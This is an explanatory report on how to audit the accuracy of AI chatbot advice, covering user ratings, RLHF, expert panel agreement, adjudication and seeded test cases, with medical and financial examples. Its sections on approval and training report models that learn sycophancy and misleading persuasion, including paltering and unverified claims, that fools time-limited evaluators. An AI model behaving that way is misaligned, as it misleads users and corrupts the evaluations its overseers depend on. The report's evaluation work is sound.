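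More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated the quality of replies to personal and workplace conflicts. Their ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when the flattery became heavy. Ratings may therefore be a decent guard against heavy flattery, but they are less likely to catch quieter agreement, such as an answer that accepts a user's mistaken belief that the ISA allowance is £25,000.

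Flattery may also make wrong answers more convincing. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when its first message contained flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though, so the people who received it may have been easier to persuade anyway.

### Who rates, and when

Most users never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the T-Tech trial, users rated only about one conversation in ten. Anthropic warns that the people who rate Claude may not be typical of its users, and that ratings probably over-represent unusually good and bad conversations. Rating a conversation also sends its full text to Anthropic, which might well put off someone who has just described a debt or a rash.

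An approval score can change a lot when the share of unhappy users who leave ratings changes. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. Users are unhappy with 200 of the wrong answers and 300 of the right ones, perhaps because the truth was unwelcome. If unhappy users leave a rating 20% of the time and contented users 5% of the time, the service gets 100 thumbs-down and 475 thumbs-up, so 17% of its ratings are negative. Now suppose a redesign makes the buttons harder to find, and unhappy users also rate only 5% of the time. With the same answers, negative ratings fall to 5% of the total.

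For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the shopping site eBay to examine how 32 AI products collect feedback. Common faults included feedback tools that were hard to find and labels that were hard to understand. A difference in approval between two services, or between two designs of the same service, may therefore come from their feedback buttons.

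The mix of people who rate can also change without any redesign. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't say why. One possible explanation they suggest is that as models improved, users had fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the rated conversations.

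Users also tend to rate an answer within minutes, whereas a rejected insurance claim or a tax penalty can take months to arrive. By then, few people will look up the old conversation to change a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

Engagement is how often people return and how long they stay. A service can measure it for every user, which avoids the bias of relying on those who choose to press a feedback button. But a return visit can mean that the last answer worked, that the user has become dependent on the service, or that the user's problem is still unsolved.

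Even people who choose to return may not be returning for the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

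Dependence looks even better in usage data. Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations involve severe reliance. In one group of these cases, users consulted Claude over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, on matters including whether to shower or eat first. If engagement were used to measure satisfaction, these users would rank among the most satisfied.

People may also keep following a source they say they distrust. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had seen the chatbot get all four answers wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation.

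### Training on approval

Approval can also change the answers, because developers use it in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose the raters approve of 90% of right answers, 90% of persuasive wrong answers and 30% of clumsy wrong ones. Correcting a clumsy wrong answer then raises its chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and so does making it persuasive without correcting it. Training on these ratings rewards both changes equally, so if persuasion is easier to learn than tax law, the model will tend to learn persuasion.

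*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after the training than before.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on human feedback increased both satisfaction and other kinds of misleading language. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80% of the total. On a test involving products for sale, the training substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The increases in misleading language were smaller on political questions, at about 4% to 10%. An expert who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss the paltering, so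 a standard for reviewing advice also needs to cover misleading impressions.

Frik and colleagues recount a case from the same year, in which OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic. One contributing factor OpenAI named was an additional training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Developers can limit the damage by training on more than ratings, and current training already draws on much else, including examples generated from written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to provoke disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of replies made the selected replies neither much more nor much less disempowering. Selecting by users'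 raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would presumably have done worse, because those ratings favoured disempowering conversations. But a preference model that doesn't penalise disempowering replies won't remove the problem either, and the prompts were artificial.

An auditor should ask whether a developer trained its model on the same kind of rating it now offers as evidence of quality. If so, satisfaction may have risen because the answers got better or because they got more persuasive, and the ratings can't show which.

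### What users can still report

Negative ratings can still help to find errors, even when their total is useless for estimating the error rate. In the example of 10,000 answers above, before the redesign, 40 of the 100 thumbs-down were for wrong answers. That is four times the underlying rate of 10%, so an expert with limited time would do well to start there. The 475 thumbs-up also included 40 wrong answers, or 8.4%, so a thumbs-up offered little reassurance. Thumbs-down ratings help to find errors only if users are unhappy with wrong answers more often than with right ones. In GAUGE they weren't, so a service should check a batch of its own negative ratings before relying on them.

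Asking a narrower question may reveal doubts that people don't act on. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, the always-right and always-wrong chatbots were equally persuasive. But when asked how often the adviser had said something incorrect, people gave the always-right chatbot 3.0 out of 7 and the always-wrong one 4.0. The third experiment didn't reproduce that difference among people without feedback, but those who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated it as more deceptive. These differences are small and come from averages over many people, but they still reveal more than the same people's behaviour did.

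Written objections are even better, especially if the feedback form includes a question about how the user knows the answer was wrong. The reply distinguishes a user who called a phone number that didn't work from one who didn't like being told to rest.

Repeat contact can also point to errors. If someone asks on Monday how to appeal against a benefits decision, and on Friday why the tribunal has sent the form back, the second question is evidence that a satisfaction survey would have missed. The user may have filled in the form badly after getting a good answer, but an expert who reads both conversations has a fair chance of telling whether the advice was wrong. To do this, the service has to link conversations by the same person, which raises privacy problems. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they could not follow users from one to the next. Even linked records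 won't show the problem if people give up on the chatbot and take the rejected form to a human adviser.

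## How does review by an expert panel work, and how far do experts agree?

An expert panel reads a sample of a service's answers and rates each one against a written standard. The smallest version has one expert and a few answers. Fowler describes a review like this in *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, written for the Washington Post. The newspaper had compiled 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Fowler picked 12 about medical problems, dating from June 2024 to July 2025, and asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to score them out of 10.

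Wachter gave four of the twelve answers a perfect 10 and four a failing score, and scored the set 6.5 overall. The answer that got 1 out of 10 had jokingly promoted two antiparasitic drugs for a man's testicular tumour. Conventional treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers, so a patient who took the drugs instead could be giving up a cure. An answer about a friend who had fainted got 6, because ChatGPT never asked how the friend was feeling now.

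The review documents some critical errors by ChatGPT, but it can't show how often they happen. Fowler chose the 12 conversations, all from users who had created shareable links to their chats. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, four failures would give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 14% to 61%. The error rate also depends on which scores count as wrong. It is 33% if only failing scores count and 67% if any score below 10 does.

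We also don't know whether a second physician would have given the same scores. Wachter admitted that he would have got one question, about an uncommon liver problem, wrong. He evidently recognised that ChatGPT's answer was good, but a reviewer who works alone and from memory will sometimes mark a right answer wrong without anyone noticing.

### The steps of a panel review

A sound review starts with a random sample of real conversations from the service's log, so that nobody can pick the striking ones. The auditor then removes names, addresses and reference numbers to protect the users, but this can also delete facts that the advice depended on. Replacing a date of birth with an age is better than blanking it out, because a reviewer can't judge pension advice without knowing the person's age.

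Next, the auditor hides which system gave each answer. Reviewers who know they are grading a famous chatbot, or their own employer's product, may go easy on it or hunt for faults. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), three physicians rated medical answers without knowing which model had written them, what instructions it had been given or what verdict any AI judge had reached. Hiding the AI verdicts matters because a reviewer who can see that a program has already flagged an answer is no longer giving an independent opinion.

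Reviewers also need the facts about the user that the auditor has decided to count, and the rules in force on the day of the answer. For example, the capital gains tax rate that applied in September 2024 was out of date by November. Afrasyab gave physicians the option of saying that they couldn't judge an answer or needed more context. Without that option, reviewers who can't judge an answer have to guess, and the auditor can't tell their guesses from considered verdicts.

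At least two people should rate each answer separately, because a reviewer who can see an earlier verdict tends to follow it. It also helps if the reviewers didn't write the marking criteria. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped to write the criteria applied them without seeing one another's judgments. When two reviewers disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

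The reviewing standard defines what counts as an error. Without a written standard, each reviewer applies their own, and the error rate depends on who is on the panel. The standard needs to cover omissions and grade errors by severity, so that a missing emergency warning doesn't count the same as a misspelt drug name. Wu and colleagues asked specialists how far the benefit of each possible action outweighed its harm, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. This let the specialists grade the harm of omitting a needed test on the same scale as the harm of recommending a dangerous one.

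A written list of error types may also help reviewers find more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged AI answers about their own papers. They noticed problems of correctness and completeness unaided, but a list of 20 error patterns appeared to help them spot subtle fabrications and faulty citations they had missed. This was a small interview study, so it is better evidence that experts miss errors than that a list solves the problem.

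Reviewers should go through an answer part by part before they rate the whole. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had readers do both with chatbot answers to medical questions. On closer review, some short answers had an error in every section, though the first readers had most often rated these answers fully accurate overall.

The last step is to mix in controls, which are answers the auditor already knows to be right or wrong, without telling the reviewers which they are. The auditor can then measure each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and notice when a reviewer is tired or has misread the standard. Controls are just as useful when someone settles disputes. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, outside graders received the eye photographs on which a screening programme and a computer had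 disagreed, along with a similar number on which they had agreed. The graders therefore couldn't assume that every photograph was a hard case.

### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who find few errors will agree on most answers even if they never find the same errors. Suppose each of them reads the same 1,000 answers and marks 100 as wrong. If they agree on 900 of the answers, they both marked 50 of the same answers as wrong, and each marked another 50 that the other accepted.

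| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First reviewer: right | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Agreement of 90% sounds excellent. But if both had picked their 100 answers at random, they would on average have both marked 10 answers wrong and 810 right, and so agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they did better than that:

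kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, the two reviewers marked 150 different answers wrong between them, but they agreed on only 50 of those, or a third. An audit using either reviewer alone would have reported an error rate of 10%, but half of the answers it listed as errors would have depended on which reviewer it used.

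One weakness of kappa is that it falls when nearly all the items belong to one category. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts judge each of 114 sections of text that were already under suspicion. The experts agreed on 81% of them, but scored only 0.05 on a close relative of kappa. Both found an error in 90 sections and both found none in just 2, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. An auditor should therefore publish the full table of judgments, since a kappa of 0.05 could also come from two people who agree about very little.

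### How far physicians agree about AI answers

The largest set of physicians' verdicts on AI answers comes from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations and marking criteria that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians read a model's reply and decided whether it met a criterion, such as one about when to refer someone for emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Nearly all of the 29,511 cases were judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

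Physicians judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is lower than in the worked example. Physicians disagreed more than average about emergency referrals (25.8%) and most about whether the model should have asked for more information (30.0%).

Differences between physicians, such as some being unusually harsh or lenient, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a panel's strictest members is therefore unlikely to improve agreement much.

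Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This supports giving reviewers more facts, but the chatbot lacked those facts too. Some of the disagreement was presumably about whether it should have answered at all, which more facts wouldn't settle. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

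Some of the disagreement between experts may come from individual experts being inconsistent. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell lasting differences of opinion from slips. They cite an earlier study in which pathologists read the same borderline breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time.

HealthBench Professional, one of several successors to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). At least three physicians adjudicated every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Adjudication gives each case a final verdict but doesn't show how often the physicians agreed beforehand. For a Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians independently approved 93.6% of the marking criteria. Specialists had already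 revised these criteria, and physicians who approve a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

Smaller studies from 2026 suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. *SycoEval-EM* simulated emergency-care patients pressing chatbots for treatment, and two clinicians judged whether the chatbot had refused appropriately. Their kappa was 0.895. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, three raters judged whether a reply was appropriate when key facts were absent. Their agreement was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. One of them was the study's author, and they rated only 50 replies.

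Agreement was lower in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), where two medically trained people graded 88 conversations. Before they resolved their differences, they gave the same grade for the handling of patient testimonials in 77.3% of conversations, for the accuracy of the evidence in 60.2% and for safety guidance in 56.8%. These figures include agreement by chance, so the real agreement was lower. Safety guidance is the closest of the three to what an audit of critical errors would measure.

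An auditor can raise agreement among reviewers by asking narrower questions, such as "Did the answer tell the user to call an ambulance?" But reviewers may then ignore a serious error that none of the questions covers, so the auditor also needs to ask what else, if anything, is wrong with the answer.

### How much the standard changes the error rate

Reviewers who agree perfectly can still produce very different error rates under different instructions. The most direct measurement of this comes from a study of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and audited the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors playing patients, American clinic visits, and scenarios the researchers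 wrote themselves.

An AI model first went through the notes 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two AI models from different companies then checked each of these candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. When they disagreed, a third model decided. The 618 candidates that survived were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

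Two of the scribes recorded findings from physical examinations, although the consultations took place by telephone. One used the name of a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose name was inaudible, and one recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. The scribes had no access to patient records, which may have made them more likely to invent names and dates. When invented names and dates are excluded, the share of notes with at least one error falls to 24.8%.

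Fox and colleagues then had one of the models review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a different instruction. They told the model to uphold a candidate error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
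|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to break ties | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates upheld by almost 70 percentage points, while adding a second reviewer and a tiebreak to the first model raised it by one point. Every candidate that the first model had upheld under the original instruction was also upheld under the new one, so the model was applying a lower standard rather than answering at random. The increase was largest for text under the wrong heading. The full panel upheld 4.3% of those candidates, because a misplaced sentence is usually defensible, whereas 88.5% were upheld under the worth-correcting instruction.

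The reviewing standard also changed how the products compared. Under the original instruction, the share of candidates upheld was about four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the new instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped ranks. A buyer who asks vendors for their error rates but not their reviewing standards could easily choose the wrong product.

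What counts as an error depends on the purpose of the audit, so none of these percentages is the true error rate. A clinic that wants tidy records has good reason to count a misplaced sentence as an error, but a regulator looking for dangerous notes has good reason not to.

### Would people respond in the same way?

The reviewers in that experiment were AI models, which may follow the wording of an instruction more literally than a doctor with 20 years of habits would. An instruction might well change human verdicts less. Fox and colleagues point out that none of the human audits they compared with their own had measured how its standard affected its results. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in those audits, compared with 23.1% in the AI audit, but the human audits also covered different products and consultations.

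Two clinicians checked samples of the AI panel's work. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had upheld, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. This is reassuring about the 618. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The clinicians were evidently applying a standard closer to the worth-correcting instruction.

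The clinicians may instead have been inclined to accept any error that someone pointed out, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Between them, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The samples included no notes with made-up errors, which would have revealed this tendency.

In a scribe vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the vendor's AI notes, while clinicians reading the same notes without help flagged 6.2%. Clinicians may therefore find few errors when they have to search for them, yet accept nearly all the errors they are shown. If so, the error rate a human panel reports depends heavily on whether its members start from an unmarked answer or a list of suspected faults, as well as on the written standard.

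The standard very likely affects the error rate when people do the reviewing too, but the size of the effect may differ. Human reviews are already hard to compare because they use different standards. T-Tech counted an error only when three of five assessors put it in the same category, whereas GOV.UK Chat's reviewers often count a partial answer as inaccurate. A panel could measure how much the standard changes its own results with little extra work, by having one group of reviewers rate a tenth of the sample against a stricter standard and another group rate the same tenth against a looser one.

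Severity grades need the same care. The physician author graded 20 omissions from a related test set against a written three-level scale, and matched the existing grade for 70% of them. The others were all one level off, which can be the difference between an ordinary error and a critical one.

### Majority vote or adjudication

Voting is the simplest way to settle disagreements between reviewers, but it can overrule the only one who noticed an error, since errors in a long answer are easy to miss. Cecil and Freedman's study gives the strongest evidence for this concern. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into sections. The first readers were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. Most answers had two or more of these readers.

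Several readers reviewed each of 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim. They disagreed on 402 sections and unanimously found an error in only six. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, who were either medical experts or professional fact-checkers. These included the 402 disputed sections, and the rest had shown some other sign of an error, usually a flag from an AI judge.

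A single first reader caught 21% of the errors, as judged by the medical experts. When a first reader flagged something, the experts agreed 87% of the time. The figures were similar when the fact-checkers were the judges, at 20% and 75%. All three groups of readers missed most of the errors, so the low catch rate was not due to the AI researchers alone.

If readers miss four errors in five, a majority vote makes matters worse. Suppose three reviewers read 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Each reviewer catches 20% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones, independently of the others. On average, the result is:

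| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three reviewers flag it | 5 | 7 |
| One reviewer flags it | 19 | 129 |
| Nobody flags it | 26 | 814 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The majority finds 5 of the 50 errors, fewer than the 10 that one reviewer would have found alone. An audit that relied on the majority would report an error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 5%. But the table also supports the other side of the dispute, because 129 of the 148 lone dissents are mistaken. Counting every answer that anyone flagged would give an error rate of 16%.

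Whether to trust a lone dissenter thus depends mainly on how often reviewers flag correct answers as wrong. If they did so 1% of the time instead of 5%, about 19 of 47 lone dissents would be right. Even then, an auditor would do better to have someone check each dissent than to accept or reject them all.

Good evidence shows that people make careless mistakes in this kind of work. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two people judged whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applied to another. They attributed 13 of their 48 disagreements to reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a keyword.

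Some people dissent far more than others. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people looked for unstated premises in political tweets. When the other four all agreed, one of the five voted against them 16.5% of the time and another only 1.4%. The frequent dissenter was just as likely to dissent when the others were split three to one, which looks more like a personal standard than carelessness. An auditor can tell whether that standard is sound from each reviewer's record on answers with known verdicts.

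None of those three studies concerned medical advice. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. Two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays and then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. Lone dissenters were right about some things but not others.

When only some members of a panel had seen a fracture, discussion almost always ended with everyone agreeing that it was there. Disputes about fluid in the lungs usually ended the other way. Most nodules that only a minority had seen were also ruled absent. For fractures, the two panels agreed with each other better when a single sighting was enough (0.75, on a scale like kappa's) than under majority vote (0.64). For nodules, majority vote did better, at 0.37 compared with 0.28. (This is agreement between panels, so it doesn't prove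 that either was right.)

Whether discussion can settle a disagreement between experts depends on what they disagree about. A fracture is hard to spot but easy to recognise once a colleague points to it. Whether a faint shadow amounts to disease is a matter of degree, so experts can still disagree after they have all seen it. Disputes about errors in advice fall into similar groups. If one of three reviewers notices that an answer quotes last year's ISA allowance, a link to the current rules should settle the matter, whereas a majority vote could wrongly overrule that reviewer. If one reviewer thinks an answer should have sounded more urgent, the other two may have equally good reasons to disagree.

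Adjudication also has problems. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. The adjudicators read the comments of whoever had alleged the error, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. They also counted some faulty citations and missing information as errors, though the first readers' instructions had largely left these out. Because of this change in standard, the first readers missed somewhat less than the 21% figure implies.

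An adjudicator should record a verdict before seeing anyone's comments, then read the comments, check the sources and record a second verdict. Group discussion doesn't always improve on this. In simulations in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, discussion helped when it made assessors more accurate. When it only made their mistakes more alike, independent assessors did better, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out.

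An adjudicator who reviews only the disputed answers cannot find the errors that every reviewer missed, which make up 26 of the 50 errors in the table above. An audit also needs to send the adjudicator a random sample of the answers that all the reviewers passed, and use the share found wrong to correct the overall estimate. Cecil and Freedman had no such sample, so even their adjudicated count may be too low.

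## What can test cases with known answers show?

In a seeded test case, the auditor settles the right answer before asking the question. Reviewers who read answers from a service's log must instead work out the right answer afterwards, and they often disagree about it. Researchers and regulators were testing human advisers with seeded cases long before chatbots existed.

For *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 American doctors. Doctors gave at least minimally acceptable care in 56% of visits when the actors described major depression and didn't ask for medicine, and in 98% when they described the same illness and asked about medicine in general terms. Records of real patients could not have shown this so clearly, because patients who ask for medicine may differ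 in other ways from those who don't.

For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office sent undercover investigators to 19 tax preparers. Only two calculated the right refund, and the errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports on 231 mystery-shopping visits that Britain's Financial Services Authority made to six retail banking firms. Investment advice, unlike a tax refund, can have several right answers, so assessors judged whether the advice was suitable. They found it unsuitable in 11% of visits. In another 15%, the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to be sure the advice was suitable.

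### The same method with chatbots

Chatbots are much cheaper to test than doctors. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, and with memory switched off, earlier conversations don't affect its answers.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, followed most of the steps of a good test. They assembled 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk. For every question, a panel of five clinicians listed the points a complete answer needed, the warning signs it should mention, the acceptable range of urgency and the errors that could plausibly harm a patient. The panel finished these lists before anyone saw an answer, and dropped questions it couldn't agree on.

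In July 2026 the researchers typed each question twice into the ordinary websites of three chatbots, in separate conversations. One researcher removed the chatbots' names and formatting from the answers and shuffled their order. Two respiratory physicians then independently marked every answer, and a third settled certain disagreements.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
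| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent between the two rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

All three chatbots answered the same questions, so none of them scored worse because its users had harder problems. The last row shows why testers should ask each question more than once. Grok's two answers were clinically inconsistent for about 15% of the questions, and a real user gets just one of them. The second round began ten days after the first, so some of the inconsistency may come from changes the companies made to their products in between.

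The test differed from ordinary use in that each question came with an instruction to answer a patient in clear and concise language, which few patients would type. A more realistic test would omit this instruction and word each case in several ways, since a small change in what the actor said greatly changed how doctors responded in the antidepressant study.

### How the questions and the marking shape the score

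An audit in *BMJ Open* found much worse results. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller's team asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) 50 questions each, and two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. They rated 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm.

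The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, as BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains. They also chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

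Even within the audit, the result depended heavily on the form of the question. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and questions with a narrow set of permitted answers produced the other nine. A different mix of questions could have raised or lowered the headline figure even if the chatbots had stayed the same.

Which? used more ordinary questions, but its marks cover more than correctness. In the 2025 test that included the mistaken ISA allowance, staff used a clean browser for every question and recorded the answers as text and video. Each of the four subject areas included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity and context, usefulness and ethical responsibility, as Laughlin describes. The total was 228 rather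 than 240 because Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so the overall score for AI Overviews is based on a different set of questions from the others' scores.

In the later test of personal finance questions, Which? took 15 questions from popular web searches, and specialists marked the answers in their own fields. Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?* reports that each of five similar criteria carried 20 points. An answer could therefore get nothing for accuracy and 18 points on each of the other four criteria, and still score 72 out of 100. That scoring may suit a guide to which product is pleasant and useful, but an audit of correctness should report accuracy separately, along with the number of critical errors.

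### When members of the public ask the questions

In all these tests, researchers typed the questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people type them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

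The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave most of them two scenarios each and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024.

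The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action, given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did far worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

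Part of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16. Only seven of those users later mentioned further symptoms. Two people described the headache scenario, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), the person told to seek emergency care had called it the worst headache they'd ever had.

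Participants also discarded some of the models' correct suggestions. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants kept an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than chance. A test in which the researcher supplies every relevant fact and marks only the model's reply will miss both the facts users leave out and the correct suggestions they discard, so it can greatly overstate the quality of the advice people end up with.

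Only the first loss clearly counts against the advice itself, since failing to ask for a vital fact can be an error in the advice. If the chatbot names the right condition and the user picks another, the advice may have been badly presented but wasn't necessarily wrong.

The comparison with models working alone may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it named any one condition on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances than a participant who lists one or two. The participants weren't ill, either. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can include and has a stronger reason to get the answer right.

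According to Riddle, OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. It did, and newer models may be better at asking questions, but scores on exam questions wouldn't show whether they are. Bean and colleagues gave the same models licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% where the people using it scored under 20%.

Replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient didn't work well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people. Across scenarios, their success at choosing the right action was only weakly related to that of real people. An auditor who wants to know what the public gets from a chatbot therefore needs to include some members of the public in the test.

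### Emergency triage

The most disputed test cases of 2026 concern triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers came from 16 variations of each of four written cases, which covered only two illnesses.

The tool recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 answers about worsening asthma, but in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it got all 128 answers right. Including those answers would lower the overall failure rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures accurately describe how the tool did on the chosen cases, but neither is an estimate for emergencies in general.

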